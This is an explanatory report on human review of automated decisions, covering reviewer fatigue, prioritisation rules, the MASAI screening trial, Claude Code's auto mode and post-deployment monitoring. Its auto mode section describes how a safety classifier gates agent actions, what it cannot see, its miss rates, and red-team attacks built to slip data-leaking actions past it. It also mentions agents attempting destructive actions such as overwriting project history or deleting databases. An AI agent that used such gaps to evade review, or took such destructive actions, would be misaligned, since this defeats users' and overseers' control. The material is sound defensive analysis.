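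Repetition tires reviewers even when errors are common. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the difference between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Routine decisions encourage the fast kind, and people don't easily switch to the slow kind mid-task, as they must when a dangerous command follows 50 safe ones. Developers call the result approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that, beyond some point, a system that sends its reviewer more actions can be less safe than one that sends fewer, because each extra request reduces the attention left for the rest.

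The loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about takes longer, and the evidence for it is thinner than for automation bias. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that treats the loss of clinical skill as a long-term risk, not a direct consequence of using AI. One study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), measured something close to it in colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop, but if the drop is real, doctors lost some of their skill within months.

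### What has worked against inattention

Many remedies are still proposals. Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen, including having reviewers record their own decision first, planting errors, rotating reviewers between tasks and deliberately making quick approval harder. They did not test these remedies, and the evidence elsewhere is uneven.

One remedy for automation bias, which Sterz and colleagues mention, is for reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these groups followed wrong recommendations less often than people who saw the recommendation and an explanation straight away. They also disliked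 the experience and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

The method suits a doctor reading a scan better than a developer supervising an agent, because the doctor can form an opinion from the image alone, while the developer would have to do the agent's job to write down the right command before each step. The benefits agency could use the method only for a sample of cases, because mixing unflagged files into the queue would add to the work.

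Planting test cases among real ones makes errors less rare for reviewers. Airports have long used software that inserts an image of a fictional weapon into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. In a 2007 study, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. The feedback probably matters as much as the extra targets. A caseworker who approves a planted error learns more from hearing about it a minute later than from reading about it in an annual appraisal, which mostly teaches them that managers try to trick them.

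If the agency added 200 planted errors to its 10,000 monthly proposals, the share of wrong files would rise from 3% to about 5%. That increase is modest, so any benefit would have to come mainly from the feedback and from caseworkers knowing that the next file might contain an error. The software would have to prevent planted suspensions from ever reaching real claimants. The results would also measure the gate's overall catch rate more reliably than any individual's. With 20 caseworkers, each would see ten planted errors a month, and a person with a true catch rate of 60% would quite often catch only four. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed test case to prompt a break or retraining, and warn that such measurements are workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

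The oldest remedy for repetition is rest. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour, but not if they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour breaks. Reading a benefits file is less monotonous than watching a dial, so the right time between breaks may differ. Anthropic's results suggest that reviewers of permission prompts should have a break well before the 50th prompt, although the study did not test whether a break would bring the catch rate back to 17%. Rotating staff between reviewing and other work should have a similar effect while also getting the other work done.

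Deliberate friction means making approval slower or harder so that the reviewer has to think. Its weakness is that it usually slows every decision equally. A compulsory 30-second wait on each of the agency's files would use 83 hours of staff time a month, 97% of it on correct suspensions. People also get used to a fixed obstacle, and a caseworker can wait out the 30 seconds without thinking about the file.

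Friction that varies with the case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 doctors with AI training received six written cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each suggestion. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the suggestions (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

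The planted errors in the earlier trial had lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points, so the warnings may have recovered roughly half of that loss, though the two trials used different models and different doctors. The design can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light caused the improvement. The warnings also depend on the other models recognising the error. If all three shared the mistake, the doctor would see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than no light.

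Clearer presentation doesn't reliably help reviewers catch more errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an AI system's reasoning don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully change their overall accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. An organisation that judged the interface by speed and user confidence would still have considered it a clear success.

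The usual remedy proposed for loss of skill is regular practice without the AI. The agency could have each caseworker decide a few files a week from the records alone. Nobody has shown how much practice is enough. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had spent years making decisions before they had the model, and a few files a week may not give a new caseworker the same grounding. It would be safer for new staff to learn the job by deciding files without the AI before they join the approval queue.

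## Prioritisation: choosing which outputs a person sees

Reviewing all 10,000 proposed suspensions at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours a month, roughly the working time of 11 caseworkers. If the agency has enough staff for only 2,000 reviews, managers have to decide which 2,000 files a caseworker will open and what happens to the other 8,000.

The agency can hold the 8,000 unreviewed outputs or let them go ahead. If it holds them, nobody wrongly loses a payment, but the agency keeps paying thousands of people who no longer qualify, and the backlog grows every month. If it lets them go ahead, there is no approval gate for those claimants. Under the ICO's draft guidance, which doesn't accept spot checks, the agency would be making 8,000 solely automated decisions a month. Prioritisation usually means letting the unreviewed outputs go ahead, and the figures below are for an agency that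 does so.

### Three ways to spend 330 hours

Suppose a caseworker who spends ten minutes on a file catches 60% of errors, as in the earlier example. If the agency picks 2,000 files at random, those files will contain about 60 of the 300 errors, and caseworkers will catch about 36 of them.

A ranking that puts likely errors near the top would do better. The agency's other records might supply one, though the model's output can't, because nothing in it distinguishes the wrong suspensions. A file is probably riskier if the wage data is old, the earnings are irregular, or appeals officers often reverse suspensions of that kind. Suppose a ranking based on these facts places 70% of the errors in the top fifth of the files. Caseworkers who open only that fifth will see 210 errors and stop 126 of them. The share of errors among the files they review will rise from 3% to 10.5%.

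The agency could also have caseworkers review all 10,000 files quickly. In 330 hours, they could spend about two minutes on each file. If they catch 20% of errors at that speed, they will stop 60.

| How the agency uses its 330 hours | Files opened | Errors in those files | Catch rate | Errors stopped | Errors that go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2,000 | 60 | 60% | 36 | 264 |
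| Ranking | 2,000 | 210 | 60% | 126 | 174 |
| Two minutes on every file | 10,000 | 300 | 20% | 60 | 240 |

The two catch rates and the 70% are assumptions, but the order of the results doesn't depend on their exact values. Hurried review would find more errors than ranked review only if caseworkers caught more than 42% of errors in two minutes. Ranked review would still find more if the ranking placed just over a third of the errors in the top fifth.

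Careful review of every file would stop 180 errors, so the ranking achieves 70% of the benefit with a fifth of the work. If caseworkers wrongly reject 5% of the correct suspensions they review, they would block about 90 with the ranking instead of 485, and 58% of their rejections would be right, up from 27%. They might also stay more alert, since people miss more errors when errors are rare.

### Routing by consequence

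An agency that prioritises decisions for human review by their consequences might start with the largest payments, or with households that have children. Staff and claimants can understand such a rule, and errors in the model's confidence scores don't affect it.

However, the rule ignores the chance of error. Suppose one suspension would do $3,000 of harm if it were wrong and has a 1% chance of being wrong, while another would do $1,000 of harm and has a 10% chance. The expected harm is $30 for the first and $100 for the second, but a rule based on consequence alone would put the first ahead. When staff time is the limit, a better measure of a file's priority is

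chance of error × catch rate × harm from the error ÷ review time

The catch rate belongs in the formula because some errors, such as those caused by out-of-date wage records, don't show in the file. A ranking without the catch rate could fill the top of the queue with cases whose errors reviewers couldn't find from the file.

### Routing by uncertainty

The standard rule for sending a person the model's least certain outputs comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which deals with pattern-recognition systems that can decline to answer. At an approval gate, declining means referring the case to a reviewer.

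*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) expresses Chow's threshold as a ratio of three costs: w_c for a correct answer, w_e for an error and w_r for a referral. If p is the probability that the model is right, acting on its answer has an expected cost of p × w_c + (1 − p) × w_e. Referral is cheaper when

1 − p > (w_r − w_c) ÷ (w_e − w_c)

Suppose a correct suspension costs nothing, a wrong one does $2,000 of harm, and ten minutes of a caseworker's time costs $6.67. The caseworker's time costs 0.33% of the harm from a wrong suspension, so the agency should refer any suspension with more than a 0.33% chance of being wrong. The average suspension has a 3% chance, so caseworkers would probably see most of the files.

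The agency can't do that, so it has to set the number of referrals instead of the cost of each one. *Abstaining Classification* describes a model by Pietraszek that minimises total cost while keeping referrals below a set share of files. In the simplest case, where all errors cost the same, the agency would refer the 2,000 files with the highest chance of error.

*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's finding that the error rate falls with diminishing returns as the system refers more cases, so the first referrals achieve the most. In the agency's ranking, about one in ten of the top 2,000 files contains an error, compared with one in 89 of the remaining 8,000. Reviewing one of those 8,000 would still prevent $13.50 of harm on average, about twice the cost of the caseworker's time. Unless the harm from mistaken rejections offsets the difference, the agency has too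 few reviewers, and a better ranking won't fix that shortage.

Chow's rule doesn't need an exact probability for every case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question where referring a case is treated as a fifth as bad as an error. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise refers the case. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same answer. But the agency's threshold is 99.67%, and telling a file that is 99.5% safe from one that is 99.8% safe would take thousands of past cases with known outcomes.

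### Confident errors

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification* calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and referrals when the probabilities are wrong.

The fruit picker's case shows who is harmed when caseworkers review the model's least confident outputs first. Having misclassified seasonal wages as a permanent job, the model might give the suspension a 99.9% chance of being correct. The file goes to the bottom of the queue, below thousands of correct suspensions with lower confidence scores. A caseworker would have had a one in five chance of opening the file under random selection, but has no chance of reaching it under this ranking, and the same thing will happen at the next harvest.

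A ranking can therefore reduce the total number of errors while leaving one group of people unprotected. In the agency's example, 90 errors fall below the cut-off. The agency might reasonably accept them, given its limited staff, if they were spread evenly among claimants, but they would be much harder to defend if 80 of them concerned seasonal workers.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a different threshold for each class of answer and reports better results on remote-sensing images. An agency could adapt the idea to groups of claimants and send more seasonal workers' files to review, but only after someone has found that the model makes errors on them. A second model might give a different answer and expose the error, unless it uses the same wage records and makes the same mistake. Reserving some reviews for randomly chosen files gives every claimant at least a small chance of review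 and supplies data for monitoring.

### Routing by who is likelier to be right

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each referral, as if reviewers were equally good at every case. Learning-to-defer systems instead estimate how likely the reviewer and the model each are to be right about a case, and give it to whichever has the better chance.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe a system with two parts. A classifier answers the question, and a "rejector" decides whether to use that answer or ask the expert. The system's loss is the share of cases in which whoever made the decision was wrong. To minimise it, the system should defer a case x when

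probability that the model's best answer is right, given x ≤ probability that the expert is right, given x

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right about a disability case that depends on technical medical records, and a caseworker has an 85% chance. In a seasonal worker's case, the model has a 94% chance and the caseworker, who can phone the employer, has a 99% chance. Routing by uncertainty would send the disability case to the caseworker first, making an error more likely. Learning to defer would leave that case with the model and send the seasonal worker's case to the caseworker.

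Training the model as usual and then comparing its accuracy with a separate estimate of the expert's can fail, as Mozannar and Sontag show. In their example, the expert judges the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. If the model is trained alone, training reduces its average error over everyone, and it probably separates neither group well. If it is trained together with the rejector, which decides which cases go to the expert, it can specialise in the smaller group while the expert handles the larger one.

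Their training method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training case, the system divides a total score of 1 among the possible answers, including "defer", and the loss is

−log(score of the correct answer) − e × log(score of "defer")

where e is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, the system can reduce the loss only by learning the correct answer. When the expert was right, raising the score for deferral also reduces it. An optional weight lowers the pressure to learn cases that the expert already handles well. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss leads to the deferral rule above. They tested the method on image recognition, hate speech detection and chest X-rays, though the experts for the X-rays were simulated.

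Real models have limited flexibility, so the guarantee is weaker in practice. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several losses based on this one may fail to find a perfect combination of model and deferral rule even when the type of model in use allows one. The paper is part of work extending the method to several experts, so that a system can choose between, say, a caseworker and a specialist.

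The basic rule also doesn't account for staffing limits. If caseworkers were better than the model on 6,000 files, it would send them all 6,000. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for controlling how work is distributed and for training when some expert decisions are missing. A fixed estimate of a caseworker's accuracy is another problem, because it will be wrong for new staff and probably for the 80th file of the day. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) concerns experts who vary.

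The agency would also struggle to collect the training data. It needs past cases for which it knows both the caseworker's decision and the correct answer, and it usually learns the correct answer only if someone investigates or appeals. The caseworkers must also have made their decisions under realistic conditions, because someone who judged old files without the model may do much worse after seeing its proposal, as the radiologists and doctors in the earlier studies did.

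With good data, learning to defer can send a person some of the errors that the model makes with high confidence. If past cases show that caseworkers are right about seasonal earnings when the model is wrong, the system can learn to defer those files to a caseworker however confident the model is. It can't do this for types of error missing from the training cases, such as those caused by a change in the benefit rules last month.

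### One radiologist or two

Swedish researchers have tested prioritisation in breast screening on more than 100,000 women. Screening has a shortage much like the agency's, because many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most without signs of cancer, and that programmes lack staff and expect more work as guidelines extend screening to more age groups.

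The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women to one of two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas.

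*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers each group's radiologists found and how many readings they did. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

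| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without significantly more false alarms. AI support also met the trial's main criterion, which allowed at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish that they fell.

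Two features of the trial's design limit what other organisations can learn from it about prioritisation. The AI group had both the routing and the marks on suspicious areas, so nobody can say how much each contributed, and the marks may explain many of the extra cancers detected. A radiologist also read every mammogram, so the trial tested who should get a second reader, whereas the benefits agency has to decide who gets a reader at all.

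The trial's safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), suggests what would have happened without that single reader. It covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The 7% with a score of 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers found. The other 36 cancers, about 15%, were in women with lower scores. Most of these women would have had no reading if the clinic had sent radiologists only the top scores. Nearly all of the 36 had scores of 8 or 9. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, about one for every 5,000 readings.

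Those figures may overstate the AI's large advantage over the agency's ranking, because they count only the cancers that radiologists found while looking at the scores. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the AI gave the top score to 87–90% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers, the ones missed at screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with that version, but still to only about 45% of interval cancers.

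Some interval cancers can't be found on the earlier mammogram by any reader. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 46 women with interval cancers and still judged 41% of them to be normal. A second reader probably wouldn't have helped the women in that 41%.

MASAI's designers also wanted the score to influence the radiologists, whom they expected to look harder at high-scoring mammograms and raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring ones. This makes some use of the effect of rare targets, since radiologists know when to expect a cancer. It could also make them careless about the low-scoring mammograms that only one person reads. The false-positive rate didn't change in the safety analysis, but Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists might come to over-rely on the AI. Most radiologists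 in the trial were experienced, and all worked at one centre with one AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused harm.

Other researchers are considering larger cuts in radiologists' reading. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, which suggests that AI triage could reduce reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. No radiologist worked under that system, so the study can't show how it would change the way they read.

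Hospitals can also use AI scores to choose who gets a scarce test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which looked at women whose mammograms were clear but whom an AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This comparison shows that the scan helped women the AI selected, but not that the AI selected better than doctors would have.

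### Software in place of most prompts

In Claude Code's auto mode, software approves most actions without a person seeing them. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in this mode unless the user or an administrator chose another setting.

Anthropic's auto mode first sorts actions by consequence. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check, as do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later through version control. An AI classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Users can write rules that always allow certain commands, but auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let the agent run any code.

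The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on each action and is set to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons through the case before deciding. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the two stages together also missed more dangerous actions than the filter alone, 17% (the rate mentioned earlier) compared with 6.6%.

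A company could instead have a person review everything the fast filter flags. That person would see about 850 requests for every 10,000 ordinary actions. To match the two-stage system, which stops 83% of the dangerous actions, they would have to catch about 89% of the dangerous actions they saw. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 14%, though their prompts came from ordinary work rather than from a filtered list.

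The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it. However, the classifier also can't check facts. If the server agent tries to delete a database, the classifier doesn't receive the list of tables that would show that it holds payroll records.

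Blocked actions don't usually go to a person either. Claude receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. These limits catch an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions, but they don't catch a dangerous action that the classifier allows, because only blocked actions count towards them.

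Anthropic examined the actions that the classifier missed and found that in most cases it had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. In Mozannar and Sontag's terms, the user has information that the classifier lacks, namely what they meant. That is a good reason to ask the user when an action is destructive and the instruction is vague.

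Chow's rule also helps to explain why Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Suppose a review costs $10 and a wrong deletion costs $500,000. Under the rule, an engineer should look at any deletion with more than one chance in 50,000 of being wrong. A test on 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed nine or so, can't support that degree of confidence. An engineer who sees a few such requests a week may also read them more carefully than someone who clicks through dozens an hour.

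Some engineers already choose which actions a person must see based on the actions' possible consequences. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. An engineer at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a similar filter, which approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. These stories don't show how many mistakes anyone caught.

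### Letting software decide

The argument for letting software choose which outputs a person sees is that reviewers have limited attention. If an agency asks for 10,000 careful reviews but funds only 2,000, fatigue and the order of the files will determine which cases get careful review. Selection by software is at least deliberate, and managers can test the ranking against closed cases and change it.

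One objection to ranking is that its mistakes can go unnoticed. In the agency's example, caseworkers would find 126 errors a month, all in the top fifth. If the agency used these to improve the ranking, it would get better at finding the same kinds of error but learn nothing about the 90 a month below the cut-off. Appeals would probably reveal only a few of those.

The agency's wrongful suspensions are accidents, but people can also exploit a routing rule deliberately. An attacker who wants an AI agent to leak data will look for actions that pass without review. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to strengthen auto mode, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed,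 and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Attackers can keep adapting, so a routing rule needs repeated testing.

Whether an organisation can claim that its ranking is safe depends mostly on whether it can find out what the ranking misses. MASAI's researchers could count the women whose cancers appeared later, because an undetected cancer often causes symptoms. If a claimant wrongly loses a payment and doesn't appeal, the error never appears in the agency's figures. The agency would have to look for such errors deliberately before it could make a similar claim of safety.

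Until it has done so, using software to decide how much scrutiny a case gets is safer than using it to decide whether the case gets any. An agency that can review only 2,000 files could keep its gate by letting no suspension take effect without approval, and reverse the ranking. Caseworkers would review the suspensions most likely to be correct, because the doubtful ones would not harm claimants while they waited. Even if the 2,000 files were only as reliable as the average file in the lower four-fifths of the original ranking, they would contain about 22 errors, and about nine wrongful suspensions a month would go through instead of 174. However, about 7,800 correct suspensions would not happen that month, and the agency would have to decide whether it could afford to keep paying those people.

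## Monitoring: what a gate cannot see

If an agency lets 8,000 suspensions a month take effect without review, it can find out how many were wrong only by checking some of them afterwards. Besides these checks, monitoring involves comparing many outputs to find patterns that a reviewer cannot see when judging one at a time.

Suppose a change in the benefit rules raises the model's error rate from 3% to 4%. The model now proposes 100 more wrongful suspensions a month, but a caseworker who reads 500 files would see about 20 errors instead of 15, and would recognise only some of them. Engineers call this kind of change drift. It can be gradual or sudden, and it makes a model less accurate by changing its data or how the data relate to the right answer.

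Other problems are just as hard to see from one file. A seasonal worker's wrongful suspension looks like an isolated mistake until somebody compares error rates for seasonal and office workers. A $4 error looks trivial on its own, but 200,000 of them add up to $800,000. Reviewers also get no warning when they tire, because a caseworker whose catch rate halves in the afternoon just approves more files.

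| | Approval gate | Prioritisation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before an output takes effect | Before review, when software or staff sort the outputs | Usually after outputs take effect |
| What it catches | Errors a reviewer can recognise in one case | No errors by itself, but it puts likely ones in front of a reviewer | Drift, bias across groups, repeated small errors, tired reviewers |
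| What it misses | Patterns across cases, and errors that don't show in the file | Errors in cases ranked as safe | Most individual errors, and patterns nobody measures |
| What it costs the agency | About 1,670 hours a month for all 10,000 files, plus delay | Little staff time, but it needs past cases with known outcomes | About 67 hours a month to re-read 400 files, more for a thorough check |

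### Changes in the data

In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put responsible AI principles into practice. They point out that a model can become less accurate while processor load, memory use and other standard technical measures stay normal. Several of the studies therefore compare a model's recent inputs with earlier ones.

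One measure for this is the population stability index. It divides cases into categories and adds up, over all categories,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the share of claimants with irregular earnings rises from 5% to 12%. The population stability index would be about 0.07, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable. An alert set at that threshold would not trigger, even though the share of claimants most exposed to the model's errors had more than doubled. The agency would do better to track that group separately.

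Input monitoring can be very fast. In one study that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, a phishing-detection system identified drift within 18 seconds. But input monitoring can't show whether decisions are right, so somebody has to check the decisions themselves. A change in the data doesn't necessarily mean that decisions are wrong. If earnings become more irregular, the harvest may have begun, or the software may be misreading a new payroll format. And if the eligibility rules change but the claimants don't, the inputs look the same while the model applies the old rules.

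### Auditing the files nobody reviewed

Suppose the agency has auditors check a random sample of 400 of its 8,000 unreviewed suspensions each month. The 8,000 contain 90 errors, or about 1.1%, so a sample contains 4 or 5 on average. About 1% of samples contain none (0.98875^400 ≈ 0.01).

If the auditors find no errors, managers can't conclude that there are none. With an error rate of 0.75%, about one sample of this size in 20 would still contain no errors, so finding none puts the rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of files checked. For the agency, 0.75% could still mean 60 wrongful suspensions a month.

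A typical result is also imprecise. If auditors find four errors, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%, or from roughly 20 to 200 wrongful suspensions a month. Small changes from month to month mean little. Even if the true error rate stays the same, a sample will contain nine or more errors about 4% of the time, or once every two years. Combining several months gives a better estimate but takes longer to reveal a sudden fault.

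These figures assume that auditors recognise every error. If they read files as caseworkers do and catch 60% of errors, they will find fewer than three on average, and none about 7% of the time. More seriously, they will keep missing the same kinds of error as the caseworkers, such as those caused by out-of-date wage records. An auditor needs evidence that the caseworker didn't have, which could mean phoning the employer. If that takes an hour per file, 400 audits would use more staff time than the agency's entire gate. A compromise is to re-read all 400 files and phone the employers for a random 100.

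Auditors should also record what the errors have in common. Suppose 80 of the 90 errors concern seasonal workers, who account for 400 of the 8,000 files. An average monthly sample would include 20 seasonal workers, four of them wrongly suspended, and 380 other people, among whom auditors would find about one error every two months. Twenty files are too few to measure the error rate among seasonal workers, but four errors among them would justify checking more. If auditors then opened 200 seasonal workers' files, they would expect to find about 40 errors.

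### Measuring the reviewers

The agency can't tell from a high approval rate whether reviewers are doing their job. If 3% of files should be rejected, a perfect reviewer and one who rejects 3% of files unread would both approve 97%. The agency needs other information to distinguish them.

The override rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, has the same weakness if managers look at it alone. In the agency's ranked queue, caseworkers reject about 216 of 2,000 files, or 10.8%. A fall to 5% could mean that the model had improved or that caseworkers had stopped reading. Planted errors, the test cases described earlier, help distinguish the two. If staff still catch 60% of them, the model has probably improved. With 200 planted errors, the agency could measure this rate to within about seven percentage points. The comparison works only if the planted errors are about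 as hard to spot as the real ones.

Time per review is easy to log and is most informative when it is very short. A caseworker who approves a 15-page file after eight seconds hasn't read it. A long review time proves much less, because the file may have stayed open over lunch. Comparing a person's morning and afternoon times can reveal fatigue, though people also get faster as they gain experience.

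Disagreement between reviewers shows whether the decision depends on who opens the file. The agency can give some files to two caseworkers, neither of whom sees the other's answer. The percentage of matching answers is misleading, because two people who each approved 97% of files at random would agree on about 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

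A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two caseworkers who each approve 97% of files and agree on 96% of them have a kappa of only about 0.3.

Low agreement between reviewers may reflect vague rules more than carelessness. When two of the researchers screened papers for Nirujan and colleagues' review, their kappa was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and 0.28 for full texts. They attributed the lower figure to ambiguity in applying the criteria to borderline studies, and settled the conflicts by discussion. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since both reviewers may miss the same errors.

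Successful appeals reveal only some of the errors that nobody caught earlier, and a fall in appeals could mean fewer errors or a more confusing appeal form. Appeals are more useful for finding the causes of errors than for counting them. If three fruit pickers win appeals in the same month, the agency should review the other fruit pickers' files without waiting for them to complain.

### Tightening and relaxing the gate

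These measurements protect claimants only if managers act on them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) that helps explain how this can fail. It treats safety as a problem of control.

Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show a basic loop in which a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about the results. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is its beliefs about the current state of the process. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* explains that real organisations stack these loops. Regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations, and operators constrain the technical system, while feedback travels back up. Accidents happen when safety constraints are missing or unenforced, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late.

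At the benefits agency, managers are the controller. Their control actions include deciding which suspensions go through the gate, how many caseworkers to employ and when to switch the model off. They get feedback from audits, planted errors, staff complaints and appeals. Suppose they believe, from last year's tests, that only 0.2% of the low-ranked suspensions are wrong. If that figure is out of date, 90 claimants a month can wrongly lose payments as a result, even if the ranking software runs as designed and every caseworker reviews carefully.

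When managers learn from the audit about the problem with seasonal workers, they can tighten the gate by holding all 400 of those workers' low-ranked suspensions for review. This would take about 67 more hours a month. At a 60% catch rate, caseworkers would stop another 48 errors, almost twice as many per hour as they stop in the ranked queue. Correcting how the model treats seasonal wages would be better still, but the gate protects people until engineers make that correction.

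Managers can also relax a gate when the evidence supports it. If auditors found no errors in 1,200 files over three months, the error rate would probably be below 0.25%, or fewer than 20 wrongful suspensions a month. The agency might then move some caseworkers to a riskier type of decision. It should keep auditing the files it no longer reviews, since the result covers only those three months.

Managers should tighten the gate quickly and relax it slowly, because the staff time and delayed suspensions that result from tightening it by mistake are less serious than harm to claimants who may never complain. They should also set the thresholds in advance, because a manager who has to meet a savings target can easily find a reason to dismiss a month's errors as unusual.

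Nirujan and colleagues found that existing tools tend to detect or document problems at one stage of a system's life, and rarely connect what happens in operation with the people responsible for acting on it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* adds that an organisation that publicly denies a problem can prolong the harm by blocking or delaying the feedback that regulators and courts need.

### Monitoring duties in the AI Act

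The EU's AI Act divides monitoring between the provider that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 72, the provider must have a plan for monitoring the system after release. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from users, and check that the system still complies with the Act.

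Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor its operation according to the provider's instructions, and to inform the provider where relevant. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The benefits agency might have to do this after finding that the model wrongly suspends benefits for one seasonal worker in five.

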